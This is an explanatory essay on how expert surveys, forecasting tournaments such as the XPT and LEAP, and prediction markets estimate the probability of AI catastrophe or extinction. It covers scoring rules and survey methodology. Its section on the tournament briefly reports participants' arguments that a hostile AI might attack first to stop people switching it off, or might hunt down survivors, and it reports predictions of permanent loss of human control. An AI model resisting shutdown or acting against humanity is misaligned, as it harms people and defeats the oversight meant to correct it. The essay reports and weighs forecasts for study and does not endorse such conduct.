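# Prediction markets and forecasters' track records as evidence on the probability of AI catastrophe

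## What is being forecast, and how is a forecaster's record measured?

Forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause mass death or human extinction. Researchers who build AI systems, amateur forecasters and people who bet online have all made such estimates, which differ by factors of ten to a hundred. One proposal is to trust betting markets, or forecasters who have been right before, over the simple average of expert opinion. This proposal is hard to judge because nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

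In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons with superforecasters, generalists who had earned that name through measured accuracy in earlier tournaments. According to Hadshar's account, written with the institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert.

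The experts' number could be more credible because they know how AI systems work, and the superforecasters' because they have a history of being right, though the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes that history as one of accuracy "over short time horizons". Giving more weight to people with better histories is called track-record weighting. Whether it makes sense here depends on what the two groups were forecasting and how forecasters acquire a track record.

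### Three different events

People use "AI doom" to mean several different events. The XPT's organisers counted a disaster as an AI catastrophe if AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million of the world's eight billion people. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, so a disaster on that scale would be well below this threshold. AI extinction means that AI wipes out humanity or reduces the population below 5,000. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Hadshar sets beside the tournament's, defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which includes a future where people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

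Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a virus that kills a billion people within two years, and the survivors rebuild. This counts as an AI catastrophe, but not as extinction or an existential catastrophe. If an AI system instead releases something that kills everyone, that counts as all three. If AI systems permanently take over every government while almost everyone lives out a normal lifespan, that is an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, but the answer to both XPT questions, on catastrophe and extinction, would be no. A person who puts 4% on the virus, 1% on the release that kills everyone and 10% on the takeover will report 5% for catastrophe, 1% for extinction and 11% for existential catastrophe.

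Actual forecasts vary with the question in the same way. The median superforecaster in the XPT gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2.13% chance and extinction 0.38%, while the AI experts gave 12% and 3%. Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from AI is 10%, over a period that runs to 2120. On extinction by 2100, the experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters'. Comparing the experts' extinction figure with the superforecasters' catastrophe figure would make the two groups appear to nearly agree.

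### Scoring a probability

Most predictions about public affairs are too vague to check. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that a pundit whose prediction fails can always claim that the event almost happened or is merely late. A probability forecast avoids both problems by attaching a number to a question with a deadline, such as whether a particular cardinal will be the next pope. The organisers then settle the question as yes or no under criteria fixed in advance. Forecasters call this step "resolution".

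One resolved question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many questions, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, describe a weather forecaster in a city where it rains on half of all days, who is perfectly calibrated just by saying 50% every morning. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, an ability psychologists call discrimination.

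The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts, takes in both qualities. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the stated probability of yes, and let *o* be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if no:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The original version adds the squared errors for both answers, yes and no, which doubles the score. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best-known tournament used that version, so comparing scores from different papers requires checking which scale each one uses.

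The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log} = -\ln(p)\ \text{if yes}, \qquad -\ln(1-p)\ \text{if no}$$

Imagine two forecasters who answer the same five questions. One says 70% to each and the other says 90% to each. Their average scores, lower being better, depend on how many of the five come out yes:

| Yes answers out of five | Brier, says 70% | Brier, says 90% | Log, says 70% | Log, says 90% |
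|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

With four yeses the Brier scores tie, because the observed frequency of 80% is midway between the two forecasts. The logarithmic score puts the cautious forecaster slightly ahead because it penalizes a confident miss so heavily (2.30 for the 90% forecaster, 1.20 for the other). A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic loss but a Brier loss of 1, the maximum. With so few questions, one different outcome can change the ranking by creating or breaking the Brier tie.

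Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Someone who believes the chance is *q* but states *p* expects to lose

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on the stated number, and it vanishes when *p* equals *q*.

The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors about small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 3% and a forecaster says 0.38%, the error adds 0.0262 squared, or about 0.0007, to the expected penalty. Saying 50% when the true chance is 52.62% adds the same amount. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds about 26 times as much as the second. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of eight about rare events and still have an excellent Brier record, and nobody reading that record would notice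 the error.

### Where the idea of trusting records comes from

The case for tracking forecasters' records grew out of a study in which experts forecast poorly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists over almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, each participant saw three possible outcomes (a government loses, keeps or strengthens its position at the next election, say) and rated the likelihood of each on a scale of 0 to 10. The specialists were overconfident, and those forecasting outside their own field did no worse than those forecasting within it. Simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past beat the experts, as Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock also found that "foxes", who were more willing to change their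 minds, outperformed "hedgehogs", who had a stronger need for settled answers.

Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that Tetlock made random guessing look better than it is by asking hard questions with a narrow choice of answers. Experts had no chance, for example, to show that they could rule out GDP growth of a million per cent. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the experts also had little reason to try hard, because the study had no public winners or losers and Tetlock had promised them anonymity to get them to take part.

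In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a contest in which five university teams forecast the same world events and were ranked by Brier score. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock 2016), more than 25,000 forecasters had made well over a million predictions in the contest by 2015. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited volunteers online and randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups of about 15, with or without an hour of training in probability. The project's best combined forecasts beat the simple average of its untrained volunteers working alone by 60% and the rival teams by 40%. After two years IARPA stopped funding the other four teams.

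Moore and colleagues analysed three years of the project's data, covering 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. That is very good calibration for difficult questions. Their calibration was worse at the extremes. They said they were absolutely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those came true.

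Each year Tetlock and Mellers took the most accurate 2% of their volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in elite teams. In their first year together, the superforecasters' averaged forecasts beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for two years later. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the project's paper on them, reports that they held their accuracy two years in a row. This is evidence of skill, because people who finish near the top by luck tend to drop back towards the average the next year. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, also found that accuracy was stable in a later IARPA competition. Tests of intelligence and thinking style helped identify good forecasters at the start, but past accuracy became the better guide as more questions resolved.

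This is solid evidence that forecasting skill exists and lasts, but it is less clear what produces it. Tetlock and colleagues asked how well their superforecasters would have done without that label. Paal reports in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* that Norway's defence research institute gathered forecasts from 1,375 people on 240 questions. The best of them, without training or elite teams, scored about as well as the American superforecasters had with their initial forecasts (−0.36 against −0.37 on a standardised Brier scale). Records can also mislead because, as Himmelstein and colleagues note, participants choose which questions to answer and when. A forecast made a week before the deadline is much easier than one made three months before, so a raw average can overstate a late forecaster's skill.

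### What the records cover

IARPA's questions covered topics such as oil prices, naval clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. They stayed open for an average of 114 days and a maximum of 549. The Norwegian questions had longer horizons, averaging 521 days, and the XPT's extinction question has a horizon of 78 years.

IARPA also left out events that it judged less than 10% or more than 90% likely, because it considered them too easy. It would therefore have excluded a question to which the experts answer 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%. The superforecasters established their record on questions in the middle of the probability scale, where it is hardest for two forecasts to differ eightfold, as these do. Hadshar acknowledges that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, to long-range forecasts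 or to events unlike those of the past.

Few long-range forecasting records exist. Paal notes that in Tetlock's study of experts, forecasts reaching more than five years ahead were about as good as random guessing. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, report more encouraging results from judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not at predicting changes to national borders, so knowledge of a subject sometimes does improve forecasts over decades.

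### Three sources of numbers

The simplest way to get a probability of AI catastrophe is to ask specialists. In an unweighted expert survey, the organisers ask a few hundred or a few thousand researchers for a number and report the median or the mean, weighting every reply equally. The respondents know the subject, and the organisers don't have to decide whose judgement is better. But nobody checks whether the respondents are good at forecasting, and they usually gain nothing by being accurate. Hadshar contrasts such surveys with the XPT, whose participants competed for prizes, wrote out their reasons and spent months revising their numbers in teams.

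Forecasts from people with track records are meant to fix the first of those faults. Most come from superforecasters, whose records are on other subjects. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 today, so for questions about dates after 2030 the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what others in the tournament will say. This gives them a reason to think carefully about the question, but it doesn't measure whether the group is right.

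In a prediction market, people trade contracts on an event. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example. A contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. A trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Traders who are often wrong lose money and therefore influence over the price, so the market in effect weights traders by their track records. It is doubtful that this works better than a well-run poll. Mellers and colleagues found that the best polls, combined with the best statistical methods, were often at least as accurate as the markets they tested. Contracts on human extinction have a further problem, because no winner would be alive to collect. Forecasting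 sites such as Metaculus don't use trading. Users enter probabilities, and the site combines them into a single figure.

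## What do surveys of AI experts say?

In October 2023, Katja Grace of the Berkeley research group AI Impacts and several colleagues emailed every researcher they could find who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Of those with working addresses, 15% replied, or 2,778 people (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). As far as the team knew, this was the largest survey of AI researchers to date. Each respondent could claim $50, whatever they answered.

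### The AI authors survey

The team asked each respondent one of three versions of a question, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Separately, the team asked nearly every respondent to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

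| What respondents estimated | Replies | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

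None of these questions covers only extinction caused by AI. The first three rows also include permanent disempowerment, so they come closest to measuring the probability of existential catastrophe. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace acknowledges that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is small.

The median also doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. On the question with no deadline, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Nobody can answer below zero, so at least a quarter of respondents said 19% or more, while half said 5% or less. The high answers pull the mean up to three times the median, and a newspaper could truthfully report either number as the average view of AI researchers.

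Some of the answers are inconsistent. Respondents asked about extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as those asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. The first can't be likelier than the second, because losing control is only one way AI could cause those outcomes. The questions went to different random groups, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe. The "extremely bad" question produced the lowest mean, though it should, if anything, have produced the highest numbers, because it covers more outcomes and assumes that very powerful AI exists. Perhaps having to divide 100% among five outcomes left less for the worst one.

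Wording had even larger effects on dates. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that even the combined answers are a poor guide to the truth. They also cite the XPT organisers' finding that changing the answer format shifted the public's estimates of AI risk by a factor of nearly a million.

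The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the date by which they expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys. Researchers may have a settled view, or 5% may be a conventional way to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers in 2019 and got a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, according to the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. That threshold is closer to the deaths of 10% of humanity than any outcome in Grace's survey,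 but the 36% is the share who found such a catastrophe plausible, not an estimate of its probability.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon". The figures in the table therefore describe what researchers thought in autumn 2023.

### Who replies

Since 85% of the researchers didn't reply, the 5% median could be too high if worried people were more likely to take part. Grace has fairly good evidence against this. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and these people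 are unlikely to have taken the survey out of alarm.

Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking harder about a topic may improve people's forecasts of it, or people may think harder about AI because they already fear it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Other samples show how strong self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% bracket and the mean was 50.5%. Self-selection explains only part of the tenfold difference, because this survey added a qualifying phrase, offered brackets instead of a blank, and was separated from the other by more than two years of AI progress. In Epoch AI's *How well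 did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of a group made up roughly of junior AI professionals gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Among Grace's respondents, 38% gave at least 10%.

Experts who have studied the danger are the best informed, but they are also the most self-selected, because few people devote a career to a risk they consider negligible. Researchers from the wider field are less self-selected but also less informed. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. A sample free of both problems would be hard to find.

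### The Delphi study

A more recent expert study produced much higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates with reasons, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included academics, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risk for large companies.

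The panel considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to weapons. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period 2025 to 2030. Assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, they gave catastrophic harm an average probability of 10% or more for 18 of the 24. The average was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false or misleading information. When the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and did not fall below 5% for any.

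These numbers depend on a broad definition of "catastrophic". An event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. Hurricane Katrina caused over $100 billion in damage in 2005, and Covid-19 killed more than a million people in its first year. Both would have met the study's threshold, but neither came close to killing 10% of humanity, which would take about 800 times as many deaths as the study required.

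Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and the reported probabilities don't separate them. An expert who gave 18% (the panel's average) to catastrophic centralisation of power may have been imagining permanent authoritarian rule with few deaths, and one who worried about false information may have been thinking of a financial crash. Saeri and colleagues also say their results are difficult to compare with forecasting tournaments, because they set the threshold for catastrophe at a million deaths and the tournaments set it at 800 million. With that higher threshold, the tournament estimates for 2030 were lower, from 0.01% to 0.35%. Superforecasters also give high probabilities when the threshold is low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), their median probability of an AI-driven event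 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, against 62% for experts.

It would also be a mistake to add the 18 risks together. If each had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

If the risks were perfectly correlated, so that one happened only when all did, their joint probability would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this probability, and they think the risks are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

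The published figures are means, which a minority of very high answers can pull up, as happened among the AI authors. The experts also rated only the risks they knew best, and people who specialise in a risk may tend to find it serious. The study is therefore more useful for ranking the 24 risks than for estimating how likely each one is. The ranking of the top risks is also imprecise, because their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

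### Estimates by individuals

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also cited other well-known estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction, Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

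Hubinger's statement is about extinction within ten years, while Amodei's is about an unspecified disaster with no date. Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI, predicted that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die". To get an overall probability from this, a reader would also need Christiano's probability that people will build it that way. Hubinger is more pessimistic relative to the surveyed researchers than a direct comparison of their numbers suggests, because the researchers' median of 5% covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and a period ten times as long.

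People who work inside AI companies may know things that outsiders don't, so their alarm deserves some weight as testimony, but it can't show what experts in general believe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects eleven individual estimates of the risk, which run from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Ten of the eleven are 10% or higher. In Grace's survey, fewer than half of the respondents gave an estimate that high on the question with no deadline. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% has little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to ask. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also reports the surveyed researchers' estimate as a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years, leaving out the word "disempowerment" and the median of 5%.

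### What expertise is worth

The best argument for listening to AI researchers is that they know the technology. They have watched methods succeed and fail, and they can tell a real advance from a good demonstration. Grace and colleagues call them "among the best-positioned to make informative educated guesses". Whether or not its forecasts are accurate, their survey showed that some people who work in AI worry about it destroying humanity, which people used to deny.

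Whether AI kills a tenth of humanity depends partly on how governments regulate it, how companies compete, who gets hold of dangerous systems and how well societies recover from shocks. Machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of these things. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their respondents "do not, to our knowledge, have any unusual skill at forecasting in general". Tetlock's earlier study of political experts is a reason to take that caveat seriously, since the specialists in it forecast no better inside their own fields than outside them.

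Grace and colleagues also observe that the answers are so widely scattered that most of them must be far from the truth. A group's average can still be accurate when its members are not, provided that their errors point in different directions and cancel out. With 1,321 replies and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, the standard error of the mean on the question with no deadline is

$$\frac{23}{\sqrt{1321}} \approx 0.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

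This small number measures only how precisely the survey estimated the opinions of the kind of researcher who replies. If AI researchers share a mistake, because they read the same papers or all overrate the importance of their field, a sample ten times as large would make the estimate more precise without correcting the mistake.

Respondents spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey, and the $50 payment did not depend on their answers. The median gave equal weight to researchers with excellent judgement and those who typed the first number that came to mind.

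## What do forecasters with good records say?

The organisers of the XPT wanted estimates from people who had already shown good judgement. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts competed for cash prizes by forecasting and debating. Hadshar swaps the two counts, but that must be a slip, because the same account records answers from 88 superforecasters. Hadshar calls the results the first public forecasts of extinction from AI by superforecasters who had an incentive to be accurate.

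### The tournament's forecasts

The tournament had 59 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, disease and other dangers. It ran in four stages, and each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments on both sides. The organisers gave prizes for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They also rewarded correct forecasts of smaller events that could precede a disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange. For dates after 2030, they relied on reciprocal scoring.

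These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Event | Group | Replies | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2030 is one in 5,000, which is 200 times the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million. The ratio falls to about 37 for 2050 and eight for 2100, so the groups seem to disagree partly about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

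A survey after the tournament supports this. The organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, arrives by 2070. Among the people who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the experts' estimate was only about twice the superforecasters'.

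The starting figures in that survey, 0.225% and 2%, come from the same tournament forecasts as the 0.38% and 3% in the table. They are lower only because about ten superforecasters and eight experts didn't answer the survey. Leaving out so few people cut the first median by two-fifths and the second by a third, so the exact values are not very informative.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, with median estimates of 4% and 2.13%. But they thought AI more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% against 0.074% for nuclear weapons. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that they expected about one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes. One possible reason is that a nuclear war would leave survivors in bunkers and on remote islands, whereas a hostile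 AI might hunt survivors down.

The teams argued about whether an AI system would try to find people living in remote places. Sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would gain little from hunting down the millions of people who live in such places. Someone who accepts these arguments could still expect AI to kill a billion people. Others replied that an AI might attack first to stop people from switching it off, might use engineered diseases or some technology nobody has invented yet, and would need to succeed only once.

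The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. The experts gave 20% and 6%. AI accounted for more than a third of the superforecasters' total extinction risk, even though they are known as the sceptical group.

The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of each. When asked to allocate $50 billion as if nobody were already spending anything on these risks, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons and the second most to AI in their final answers. Hadshar's explanation is that they considered AI underfunded at the margin.

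### Doubts about the tournament

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament and was more worried about AI than most, didn't notice any participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. In an account that Scott Alexander quotes on the blog Astral Codex Ten, McCluskey says the organisers seem to have picked experts because they had published something respectable on a catastrophic risk. His impression comes from dealing with only a small fraction of the 169 participants. If it is right, the tournament was a weaker test of technical knowledge against general judgement than it appears.

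McCluskey also thought the organisers gave participants too many questions. They assigned each person at least 15 and encouraged everyone to look at more. This left little time for the issues McCluskey thought mattered most, such as how suddenly AI might go from human ability to something far beyond it. One participant believed that how an AI could understand cause and effect was a great mystery. McCluskey pointed them to research that persuaded them the problem might be solvable, but suspected they had other doubts that the two never discussed.

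The briefing material may also have introduced error. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. People who have just seen a number tend to give answers close to it, and the experts' median for catastrophe by 2050 was 5%. The superforecasters had the same material and answered 0.73%, so if the list influenced the experts, it had much less effect on the people with forecasting experience.

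Alexander considered whether bad incentives or bad forecasters could explain the low numbers, and rejected both explanations. Where history offered guidance, as on global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, the groups made sensible forecasts that were close together. They diverged on things that have never happened, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and an AI catastrophe. This pattern is a good defence of the participants' competence, but it gives little support to their AI forecasts, because when two groups differ eightfold, at least one of them is badly wrong.

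The tournament ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after GPT-4 had also come out, and most of them didn't want to change their forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the organisers report that superforecasters and experts didn't materially change each other's views through discussion during the tournament. They also acknowledge that even skilled forecasters may be limited in what they can foresee about unprecedented events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress in AI by more than the experts did, which is a reason for caution about their lower estimates.

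### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began LEAP, a panel that answers new questions about AI in repeated surveys, to track how opinions change. The panel includes AI experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned the title in the IARPA contest more than a decade ago. The others were among the most accurate forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public site for predicting world events.

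Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and together wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation. They put in far more effort than the respondents to Grace's survey, but far less than four months of discussion with teammates would take.

The ninth wave (19 May to 10 June 2026) asked about AI catastrophe, defined as in the XPT. The panel considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the experts' median forecasts without any assumption about AI progress.

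| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from slow to rapid progress. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Even so, experts who assumed that machines would match the best humans at everything by 2030 put the chance of a catastrophe by then at only 1%. They thought most of the danger would come in the decades that follow.

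LEAP's experts gave 5% for catastrophe by 2100, while the XPT's AI experts had given 12% four years earlier. The whole difference could come from who answered, rather than from experts becoming less worried as AI improved. The two panels were made up of different people, and the XPT's had only about 30 AI experts, whom the organisers apparently chose for their work on catastrophic risks. LEAP's 5% is closer to the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% than to the XPT experts' 12%, so the choice of experts may matter as much as the choice between experts and superforecasters.

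Forecasters with high estimates and those with low ones agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen before a disaster reached 800 million deaths. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

Forecasters do expect smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters a 70% chance, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the public's 35%. Both groups thought that if such an event happens at all, there is a 50% chance it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance it happens by 2031. Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035 for the median expert and 35% for the median superforecaster. Both groups most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors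 that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as causes, followed by military systems.

Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic here than the experts about an event that kills 50 people, so it is hard to say they simply don't believe in AI risk. In the XPT, they were much more optimistic than experts about an event that kills 800 million. Someone could hold both views by expecting frequent accidents and trusting people to respond to them.

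The panel's forecasts about regulation give that position some support. Both groups gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and the median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't settle the question, because the criteria covered only restrictions on a first release and Anthropic had already released both models.

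Wave 9 also covered harms that the definition of AI catastrophe leaves out. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040, a change that could happen without any deaths.

Experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. In the rapid scenario they gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, including 10% from AI. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to disaster, so that it is hard to imagine a future pandemic or war to which it contributes nothing. The share therefore depends on how much AI has to contribute before a forecaster counts it as the cause. Someone who thinks a nuclear war in 2060 would involve AI in some way could reasonably count it as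 either an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one.

Other LEAP questions will produce a record much sooner. The median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion for 2025. Anyone can check such forecasts against the FBI's figures. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan advises LEAP and thinks it extremely valuable, but he rejects probabilities of AI extinction. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, he and a co-author argue that no validated model or method lies behind them. On this view, the panel could forecast cybercrime well and still be a poor source on extinction.

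LEAP's superforecasters have raised their estimate of AI's importance. In the first wave, their most common answer, chosen by 38%, was that AI would most likely turn out to be the "technology of the decade". By the eighth wave, it was "technology of the century", chosen by 43%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. McCluskey had found that many superforecasters in 2022 suspected recent progress in AI of being hype. Those who now expect AI to matter more than any other invention of the century can no longer base a low estimate of catastrophe mainly on that suspicion.

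### A mistake about scenarios

*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's first report on the panel, mistakenly presented 23% and 28% as the probabilities of rapid and slow progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

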